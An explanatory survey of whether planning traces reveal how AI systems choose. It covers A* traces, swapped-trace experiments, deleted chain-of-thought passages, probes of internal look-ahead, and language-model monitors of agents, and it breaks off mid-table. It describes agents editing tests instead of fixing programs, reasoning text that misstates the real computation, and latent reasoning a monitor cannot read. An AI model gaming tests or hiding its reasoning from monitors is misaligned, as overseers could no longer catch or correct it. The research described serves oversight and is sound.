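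### Would readable states be enough?

A defender of search logs could argue that MuZero's log is exact and only its states are obscure, so developers should build planners with readable states and keep the logs. That advice is good but incomplete. Readable states let people and scripts catch impossible predictions in the Tug of War trees. The decoder reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that developers needn't always give up much performance to make states readable, although a state that people can read directly is safer than an image decoded from an unreadable one.

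But AlphaGo and KataGo already had readable states, since they searched real Go boards with the rules built in. AlphaGo still answered Lee's wedge badly, and KataGo valued doomed positions at 99%. The server's state was also readable, as three plain numbers, but it left out the backups. Readable states also don't explain the priors, which come from a network that might do some look-ahead itself before the search begins.

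Developers have to look for these faults in other ways, but the log can help them decide where to look. They can rerun the search and force it to try moves that had zero visits, and someone can compare the exact record of states with a list of things the company must not lose. For faults in the value network, KataGo's history suggests training an opponent to find them, because an opponent trained in one research project found a fault that years of public use had missed.

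## When a language model writes out its search, does the text show how it chose?

A search log omits a good deal, but it does record the calculation that picked the move. A language model's written search may not.

It is hard to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it chose when that reasoning is ordinary prose, because nobody can specify exactly what correct deliberation would look like. Researchers work around this in two ways. Some train small models to write the log of a real search algorithm, which a program can check line by line. Others remove passages from a large model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes.

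### Teaching a model to write A*

Researchers first trained models on search logs to make them better at planning. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) ran the search algorithm A\* on mazes, logged every step, and trained Transformers to write the log followed by the shortest path. Each line of the log has the form "create x y cG cH" or "close x y cG cH". "Create" puts the cell at (x, y) on a list of cells to explore, and "close" takes it off the list and explores its neighbours. G is the number of steps from the start, and H is the estimated number left to the goal, ignoring walls.

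Here is the log for a 3×3 maze that starts at (0,2) and has its goal at (1,0):

```
create 0 2 c0 c3
close 0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2
close 0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0
close 1 0 c3 c0
```

The only move from the starting cell, (0,2), is to (0,1). From there the search finds two cells, (0,0) and (1,1), each with two steps taken and one to go. It explores (0,0), finds the goal next to it, and stops, so (1,1) stays on the list unexplored. Tracing the path back from the goal gives a three-step plan: (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0).

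The models reproduced A*'s output without a wrong token (the words and symbols a model writes one at a time) on more than 90% of test mazes, even though the logs ran to thousands of tokens. Lehnert and colleagues then had a model write several searches for each training problem, kept any that was shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on those. The resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of unseen puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban, with about a quarter fewer search steps than the A* program. Searchformer no longer imitated A*, and the selection didn't require the shorter text to be a valid search of any kind.

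In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did something similar with Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small case, making 10 from 2, 3 and 5 with each number used once. The search tries 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is left over, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads only to 11 and 1. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 = 10.

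The training text included all the dead ends. Models trained on it were 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best solutions, and after further training they solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems. Writing out a search helped, but neither project measured how often a right answer followed a faulty search.

### Replaying the search

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, wrote a program that checks a model's A* trace by carrying out each line in order on its own lists of open and closed cells. The trace fails if it creates a wall cell or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never reaches the goal. It also fails if the plan at the end isn't the one the trace leads to. In the small maze above, a trace that closed (1,0) straight after (0,1) would fail even if its plan were good, because the search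 hadn't found (1,0) yet.

The researchers trained a model with about 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 500,000 mazes without loops, each 30 by 30 cells. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. A second model, trained on cave-like mazes with loops, solved 56.2% of mazes of that type, and 81.1% of its correct plans followed a valid trace.

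They trained another model on 50,000 loop-free mazes and tested it on problems longer than any it had seen. They measured a problem's difficulty by the length of the trace A* produces when solving it.

| Length of A* trace (tokens) | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
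| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The last row is based on only about 81 correct plans, of which about 42 had valid traces. Some decline is expected, because a single error invalidates the whole trace and longer traces have more room for errors. But if errors were equally likely at every token, the figure in the last row would be near 78%. The model's traces got worse on unfamiliar lengths, but some of its plans were still correct.

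An invalid trace doesn't prove that the model found its plan some other way, just as a person can miscopy a digit in a long calculation and carry on with the right one in mind. The failures that most suggest the model did find its plan another way are those in which the trace followed every rule of A* but the model then wrote a different plan. This happened in about 8% of the loop-free model's responses and 7% of the cave model's, across five kinds of test maze. Even then, the model may have relied on the trace and misread the path in it.

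### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues next paired every maze in the training data with a trace from some other maze, while keeping its own correct plan. A model trained on this data writes out a search of a different maze and then has to solve the one it was given. It solved 83.3% of the loop-free mazes, though none of its traces was valid. The model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and a model trained on plans alone solved 10.0%.

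The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusted each model by rewarding correct solutions. The table shows each model's results before and after this step, on the type of maze it had trained on.

| Training mazes and traces | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97% → 98% |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
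| Cave-like, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Cave-like, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The cave model became much more accurate while its traces stopped being proper A* searches. That didn't happen to the loop-free model, and two models are too few to say why. A reward for correct answers doesn't directly reward valid traces, so developers who want valid traces can't assume that this kind of training will preserve them.

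A search of the wrong maze may help because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it has to answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites experiments in which meaningless filler sometimes served the same purpose as written reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than the text's meaning. Accuracy dipped when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered once they had swapped them all. A model can therefore need a written search to answer well even when the text is useless to a reader.

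The swapping experiment doesn't show that the model trained on correct traces ignores them too, because two models can solve the same maze by different methods. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought necessary if changing it changes the answer, and points out that transcripts alone can't establish this. To test the model trained on correct traces, someone would have to alter a line in its trace and see whether the plan changed. The maze study doesn't report such a test.

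These models are small and were trained only on mazes, so Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model about 20 times larger, and with A* traces written as English sentences. On familiar mazes, the model reached 99.7% accuracy after training on plans alone, so traces could add almost nothing. On a harder type with long corridors, it solved 78.2% after training on plans alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones.

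Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model with swapped traces did far better than the untrained model, which solved about 1%. But the model with no traces also did far better than the untrained model. In the corridor mazes, the benefit of the traces came from their correct content.

The maze models also give reason to doubt that a long trace is a sign of hard thinking. On familiar loop-free mazes, the model wrote more when A* needed more steps, but this correlation disappeared on cave-like mazes. The model was also given 100 grids with no maze, where a few steps would have reached the goal. It solved five and often kept writing until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens.

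### When the content starts to matter

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why irrelevant traces work in one experiment and fail in another. The researchers trained small models on artificial word problems in school arithmetic, where a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. In one example, a step should add Q and w, but A and Q both equal 21. A model that adds A and w gets the right number, but its trace fails because it used the wrong quantity.

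The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had the right format and correct arithmetic, and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. A person skimming these traces would probably have accepted them.

With swapped traces, a model still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, but most of those problems were short. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. The ordinary model solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems. On longer problems, the model with swapped traces did little better than a program that always answers zero, which is right about 15% of the time. The model seems to need a trace about the problem it is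 solving when the calculation is long enough.

Models trained with 10% of the text shuffled produced no traces that passed the checker, yet they scored 60.1% on the longest problems, slightly above the 58.0% for models trained on clean text. With 30% shuffled, the score fell to 27.8%. An invalid trace can therefore be anything from a garbled account of the right calculation to a tidy account of the wrong one, and a reader can't tell which from a low validity score.

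### Does the model act on the branches it writes?

Models that write in ordinary prose need a different test. Chen and colleagues ran a four-in-a-row tournament and took 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full text they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree, adding only moves that the model explicitly considered in the text.

A language model could easily make mistakes when turning traces into trees, so a person also transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases and usually differed by a single move in the rest. GPT-5 found 97% of the first moves but 84% of those at depth four, so the deeper parts of the trees are somewhat less reliable.

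The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, depending on the model. Earlier estimates for human players of the same game were 4 to 6 moves, but researchers inferred those from the players' moves, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often models won.

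This raises the possibility that the models weren't using the deeper moves. To test it, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a model's move. All four score a board with a function h, which counts patterns such as three in a row and gives credit for central positions. In the three rules that use the tree, a position with nothing after it has the value h(s), and any other position has the value

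V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(next)

V(next) is the value minimax picks from the following positions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later moves count.

- The full-tree rule sets γ to 1, which is ordinary minimax.
- The myopic rule sets γ to 0. It scores the board right after each candidate move and ignores everything beyond.
- The discount rule picks whatever γ fits the model's moves best.
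- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move with h.

The rules can lead to different moves, as the earlier four-in-a-row example shows. Under the full-tree rule, (2,4) is worth 0.3 after the opponent's best reply, so (0,3), at 0.5, is chosen. The myopic rule leaves (2,4) at 0.7, so (2,4) is chosen. With γ at 0.25, (2,4) is worth 0.6 and is still chosen. The choice changes to (0,3) only when γ is above 0.5.

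One of the 14 models produced too few usable trees. For each of the other 13, the myopic rule fitted the moves best, and the best value of γ was close to zero. On 1,748 turns, exactly one of the myopic and full-tree rules predicted the move correctly, and on 1,236 of those it was the myopic rule. The myopic rule also beat the no-tree rule, so the list of candidates in the text helped to predict the choice.

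A poor scoring function could produce this result by misjudging the deeper positions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general function that made no assumptions about which patterns matter. The myopic rule still fit better than the full tree for all 13 models. For three of them, though, the best γ was between 0.21 and 0.44, so the deeper moves may have had some influence on their choices.

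### Deleting a branch

A rule that predicts a model's moves may still be wrong about what causes them. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning from three of the models and had each model choose a move again using what remained. They always removed the paragraphs containing the final decision so that the model couldn't just repeat it.

| Text removed | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
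| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest unchosen branch | 0.0–1.2% |
| Final decision and the whole chosen branch | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, with first-step paragraphs put back | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, with second-step paragraphs put back too | 2.1–3.7% |

The text about the chosen move had a large effect, but most of that effect came from paragraphs that discussed only the model's own first move. Putting back paragraphs about the opponent's reply lowered the rate by at most 2.1 percentage points in any model, too little to distinguish from no effect.

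*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that a model uses to compute its answer from traces that rationalise the answer afterwards. The four-in-a-row traces don't fit neatly into either group. The models used the text, but apparently as a list of candidate moves with a quick impression of each, rather than as the look-ahead search it appears to be.

This test can miss the influence of deeper search, because a first-step paragraph can contain a verdict, such as "(2,4) looks weak", that the model wrote after working through the opponent's replies. Putting that verdict back also puts back the result of the deeper search. Deleting the replies and having the model regenerate everything after them would show whether they had shaped the verdict. The fitted rules make it less likely that deeper search influenced the choices in this way, since values backed up from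 the deeper moves predicted the choices worse, but they don't rule it out.

Even with the entire chosen branch removed, the models played the same move on 40% to 68% of turns, so their choices didn't depend entirely on that branch either. The input still included the board and the models' opening remarks about it, which were evidently often enough to produce the same move.

Chen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the short-sightedness. A Transformer may have trouble carrying values back through a tree spread over pages of text. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring its own predictions may also be the better choice if they are often wrong a few moves ahead, as WebDreamer's were when it predicted the results of more than one click.

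All of this evidence comes from one board game, and the deletion test covers three models. If agents doing office work behave the same way, one could write that deleting a folder will break tomorrow's backup and then choose as if it hadn't written that. A reviewer who found the sentence would know that the agent had mentioned the risk, but couldn't assume that it had weighed the risk when choosing.

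### Marking where each step starts

In the LinTree experiments described earlier, models performed better when Kang and colleagues labelled each step with its starting state. One of their measurements is also relevant to whether the answer follows from the text.

The researchers counted the failed runs in which the written search reached the goal but the model then wrote a wrong plan. In Sokoban, after reinforcement learning, these made up 71% of failures without the labels and 45% with them, or about 10% and 5% of all puzzles. The comparison slightly overstates the labels' benefit, because without them the researchers had to count a search as successful whenever the visited states could be joined into a path, even if the model had not joined them.

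The model's plans would match its searches more often if it were taking each plan from the written search, but also if it had simply become more accurate at both searching and planning. Kang and colleagues didn't edit the searches to see whether the plans changed, so the result is encouraging for faithfulness but doesn't establish it.

The labels also help oversight in a simpler way, by letting software identify what each step is supposed to do. Kang and colleagues used this to block impossible moves, such as walking into a wall, as the model wrote them. The software needed the labels to determine which state each move started from. With this blocking, the success rate in Sokoban rose from 89.6% to 98.9%.

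Their reinforcement learning also differed from the maze study's in that it rewarded a model only when both its search and its plan were valid. This is an obvious remedy for the decline in the cave model's traces, but it works only where a program can check whether a search is valid, and nobody has such a program for an agent's prose about a customer's refund.

### Should anyone read the text as thinking?

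The group behind the maze experiments argues from results like these that calling the text "thinking" is wishful and gives users false confidence (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*). When DeepSeek's R1 model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, its developers presented this as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the only difference between the model before and after the "aha" is one more token in the text.

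Kambhampati and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people saw a model's answers, either alone or with its reasoning, and had no way to check them. Seeing the reasoning made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers. The researchers would rather have users rely on independent checks of the solution and let models write whatever helps them most, even if nobody can read it.

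Their position is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that some passages may correspond to real reasoning, but think this could be an accident of training on human writing and may fade as developers reward only correct answers. They also exempt tool calls, which have effects outside the model, and research into how the tokens help the model itself.

Researchers who want to monitor chains of thought for safety take the other side. If Korbak and colleagues are right that long series of dependent steps must pass through the text, a trace is most informative on tasks the model cannot do without one. METR's results with difficult maths problems also suggest this.

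The swapped mazes are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this argument. The maze model plainly needed its text, because without any it solved 10% of mazes instead of 83%, yet the text was about a different maze. A model can therefore need to write something without needing it to be true. The arithmetic results support the case for monitoring better, because there the irrelevant traces stopped working once the calculation became long. The argument is probably sound for long chains of dependent steps, but nobody can tell by looking at a task whether it requires one.

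The two camps are also partly asking different questions. Kambhampati's group wants to know whether the text is a valid derivation of the answer, while monitoring requires only a reliable sign of misconduct. In one case, Li and colleagues found a monitor useful even though nobody could explain how the models had arrived at their answers. They gave models factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority, and the monitor correctly separated the answers that the hint had changed from those it hadn't. Seven analyses of the models' internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

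Checking the solution, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, is clearly the better method for a maze. It's less adequate for an agent that has to make a program pass its tests, because the agent might edit the tests. Their exemption for tool calls allows for a record of the agent's actions, which would show the edits but not why the agent made them.

Investigators look for reasons in the text. Puduppully and colleagues mention a METR investigation of a large group of interacting agents, in which one agent considered, in its trace, giving up its own success for the good of the group. The agents' messages and commands can show that they worked together, but the claim about why this agent did so depends on its written reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes changing a step that should matter and checking whether the outcome changes as it should. For the METR case, that would mean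 restarting the agent from the same point many times, with and without the passage about sacrifice, and comparing what it does next.

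## Can a network plan without leaving any trace?

Deleting passages from a written search can't reveal look-ahead that a network does entirely in its internal activity. A developer has to look inside the network to find it.

### Probes, patching and steering

A network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns its input into an output. Researchers test for look-ahead by reading or changing these numbers.

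A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. For example, a researcher records a chess network's activations in thousands of positions, notes which move was best two turns later in each, and trains the probe to predict that move. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain information about the future move. But the network may not use that information, and a powerful probe may compute the move itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and train similar probes on a network with random weights for comparison.

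Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on two nearly identical positions, copies the activations for one square from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the network now selects a different move, its choice depended on something in those activations.

Steering means adding a vector that represents a concept and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. In a box-pushing game, a researcher might add the vector for "a box will go right from here" at one square and see whether the agent later pushes a box right from that square.

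### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that works much like AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network alone, without the tree search. With a single pass per move, this network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The first move throws away a knight unless the rook move follows. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.)

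They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller version could not. For each one, they found a small change to the board that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time.

In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. The square that differs between the boards and the square where the first move lands also matter, for obvious reasons. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

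Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network. The 92% applies to hard puzzles with one clearly best line that Leela had solved, so it is weak evidence about ordinary positions.

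These experiments followed only one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked at longer lines and found that the fifth and seventh moves also affected the choice, though a probe could read the seventh only poorly. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. For example, one component mattered much more when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved.

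Cruz then took 609 puzzles in which Leela had two close candidates for the first move. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the later moves of both lines influence the choice. This is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of one move raises that of the rest.

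### Look-ahead inside a logged number

In normal play, Leela's policy network supplies the priors for a tree search. The search log would record each prior as one number, although the network may have looked several moves ahead to produce it.

In the earlier example, a program with 100 simulations gave move A a prior of 0.60 and chose it over B. If this prior depended on internal look-ahead as much as Leela's choice did in the average puzzle, disturbing the look-ahead would lower the prior to about 0.19. If B gained what A lost, and both moves kept their average values, B would get about 75 of the 100 visits and the program would play B. A developer with the log could work out that the prior had determined the choice, but not that the prior depended on a move two turns later. The puzzles were unusually hard, so the effect in an ordinary position may be much smaller.

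A low prior is just as ambiguous. The network may have given move C a prior of 0.01 because it had found a refutation, or only because C looked like moves that usually fail. The version of Leela in these experiments learned from the results of an earlier version's tree searches, so its priors may well contain conclusions that the earlier version needed a search to reach.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

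In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied one kind of Sokoban-playing network in unusual detail. It is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next, and it runs through its three layers three times before each action. It learned the game from rewards alone, without a programmed planner or a separate transition model.

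In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call a network a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Each prediction used only the 32 activations for that square. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

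The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed a short route that was impossible and then switched to a longer one. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route, and counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

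| Route changed | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random vectors sometimes worked too, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any way, but the difference is large.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its plan. It has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. The plan develops as follows:

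- The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
- Learned weights extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a straight line more strongly than a turn.
- At a wall, the numbers become negative. The same weights carry the negative numbers back along the route, which erases its last part and lets another branch grow.
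- If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. They could make the agent take a different action of their choosing 88% of the time by editing the box and agent channels. In one level, they changed the negative numbers near a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall.

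The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because short routes connect first, and its plan contains no measure of length. Watching the agent could not reveal this, since an observer would assume that it compares the lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues discovered it by planting two partial routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route.

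The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks of this design, but a network with a different design might solve Sokoban differently.

### Planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes a poem, it sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line, instead of looking for one when it reaches the end. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

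To see how the model wrote a rhyming poem, the researchers built an approximate copy of parts of the network out of "features", components that often match a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the wording earlier in the line to lead up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the rabbit poem, changing the features at any other point had no effect.

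The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the others, or the researchers' copy of it may have lacked the right features. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

Experiments on other models have had mixed results. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, with more success in larger models. But when they patched those activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on them. The probes alone would have suggested planning in all three families.

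*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. The two results can both be right, because a strong artificial signal may change the output even where the model's own signal is too weak to affect it.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both the later word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a". When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

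### Words the model doesn't write

Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably solve this problem. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. But internally, one set of features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to read such intermediate content without deciding in advance what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. For an activation vector h from a middle layer, it gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

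scores = W · norm(J · h)

J is a matrix that describes how a small change in that layer affects the final layer, at the same point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. W is the matrix the model uses to convert the final layer into token scores, and "norm" rescales the vector before that conversion. The activations make the model more likely to write the highest-scoring tokens at some point, though it may never write them.

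In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it, and the readout showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby". In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the readout even when the model's output didn't state such thoughts.

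The lens misses a lot, however. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The part of the activations that it can express as a short list of words never accounts for more than 10% of their variance. Swapping this small part changes what the model reports far more often than swapping the rest. But the model also uses information that the lens doesn't show. For example, Sonnet correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the question was about parts of speech.

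A word's presence is also hard to interpret. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the readout more often than when they didn't mention it. So a reviewer who found "delete" in an agent's readout couldn't conclude that the agent intended to delete anything.

### Models that reason in vectors

An ordinary language model turns the result of each pass into a token, which becomes input for the next pass. A developer can instead feed the final vector back into the first layer repeatedly and have the model produce text only at the end. The vector has thousands of numbers and could hold several unfinished options at once, whereas a token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary.

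If a model can work through long chains of dependent steps without writing them out, Korbak and colleagues' main argument for reading its written reasoning would not apply. The model might solve a hard problem and leave a reviewer with only the answer.

The Sokoban network already does something like this on a small scale, developing its routes over repeated passes without ever putting them into words. Taufeeque and colleagues could recover the routes partly because the activations have the same layout as the board, so each number belongs to a particular square. A language model's vectors have no such layout. The Jacobian lens instead relies on a link between a model's activations and the words it might write. But if the vectors only have to be useful to the next pass, training may not preserve that link, just as MuZero's training doesn't require its latent states to describe a board.

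### Could these readings replace a trace?

Someone who reads a planning trace wants to know which options the system considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose the one it did. Researchers have recovered a good part of this, including dead ends, for one network design playing Sokoban, but they had to inspect every channel by hand.

The other recoveries contain much less. In chess, they consist of a few moves from one or two lines, with no value attached to each, and in poems, of a word or two. The lens works on any text, but it lists words without the links between them. A readout of "delete", "backup" and "risk" could come from a model that has rejected a deletion because it would destroy the backups, or from one that is about to destroy them.

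Probes are also hard to extend to everyday work. To train one, researchers need examples labelled with what happened later. In Sokoban, a box on a given square can only leave in one of four directions or stay for good, but nobody can list everything an office agent might do. For now, these methods are more useful for checking a specific suspicion about a model than for showing a reviewer what the model is planning.

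### Search or stored patterns?

A sceptic can accept all the chess measurements and still deny that Leela searches. The network learned from a huge number of positions, and it may have stored the knight sacrifice and the rook checkmate together as one pattern. A probe could then still read the rook move, and patching its square would still worsen the network's choice of move, even though the network had worked out nothing new about the position. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

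Some of Cruz's results fit the sceptical reading, such as the finding that the network treats different types of puzzle differently. Others fit it less well. The same component seems to respond to a pattern of captures whether the pattern occurs at the start of a line or several moves in, which suggests that the network has an operation it can reuse.

Whether a network searches or relies on a stored pattern matters for oversight. A stored pattern is most dependable in situations like those in training, which developers can test, but a network that searches could find a harmful route in a situation nobody had tested.

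One way to distinguish planning from recall is to change the task so that the familiar continuation fails for a new reason. Cruz suggests using positions that were not in the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. The Sokoban network does well on such tests. Bush and colleagues found that it still formed plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, so it can't have stored a solution for a 40-by-40 level, but it solved one after they strengthened the weights that extend its routes.

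A more direct experiment is to edit one predicted future inside the network and see whether the later steps change to fit. A network that searches would compute a new continuation from the edited state, while one that relies on a stored pattern would tend to keep the old continuation or produce an incoherent one. The false signal at the wall was an edit of this kind, and the Sokoban network extended its route as if the wall were not there. The chess studies show that disturbing a future move makes Leela's choice of move worse, but they don't show that Leela then finds the right continuation for a different future.

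Researchers could try this on a language-model agent by swapping concepts, as they did with soccer and rugby. For example, when an agent is about to delete a folder of old downloads to free space, researchers could replace its internal representation of "downloads" with "backups", without changing any text, and see whether it looks for another way to free the space.

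## How much misconduct does a monitor catch by reading an agent's deliberation?

Nobody can run experiments like these on every decision of every agent. A company with thousands of agents needs a check that takes less work and can run all the time. Companies usually use a language-model monitor that raises an alarm when something an agent writes or does looks wrong.

### What the monitor reads and reports

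Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent edits the program's tests instead. An action-only monitor receives the commands the agent ran, their results and its final message. These show the edited tests but don't prove that the agent cheated, because tests sometimes need correcting. A reasoning-only monitor receives the chain of thought, where the agent might have written that the repair is too hard and that changing the tests will be quicker. A monitor that receives both can also compare the agent's reasoning with its actions.

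*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) adds a baseline monitor that reads only the task. Some tasks tempt agents to cheat far more than others, so this monitor may do quite well. The benefit of reading the agent's reasoning is the improvement over this baseline.

A monitor often returns a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the software stops the agent or sends the run to a person. Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags.

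To measure how often a monitor catches misconduct or raises false alarms, researchers need runs that they already know to be good or bad. Coding tasks are popular because hidden tests can reveal a program that only appears to work. Agents seldom misbehave when researchers need examples, so researchers often provoke misconduct or train a model to commit it. The monitor may do worse on misconduct that arises in some other way. A low false alarm rate is also hard to confirm. If a monitor raises no alarms in 300 good runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

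### One bad run in a thousand

Serious misconduct is presumably rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good runs. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

Catching all 100 bad runs would hardly change this share, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to almost half. The developer can get fewer false alarms by raising the threshold, at the cost of missing more bad runs. With made-up but plausible numbers, the choice might look like this:

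| Threshold | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Real cases per 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 9 |
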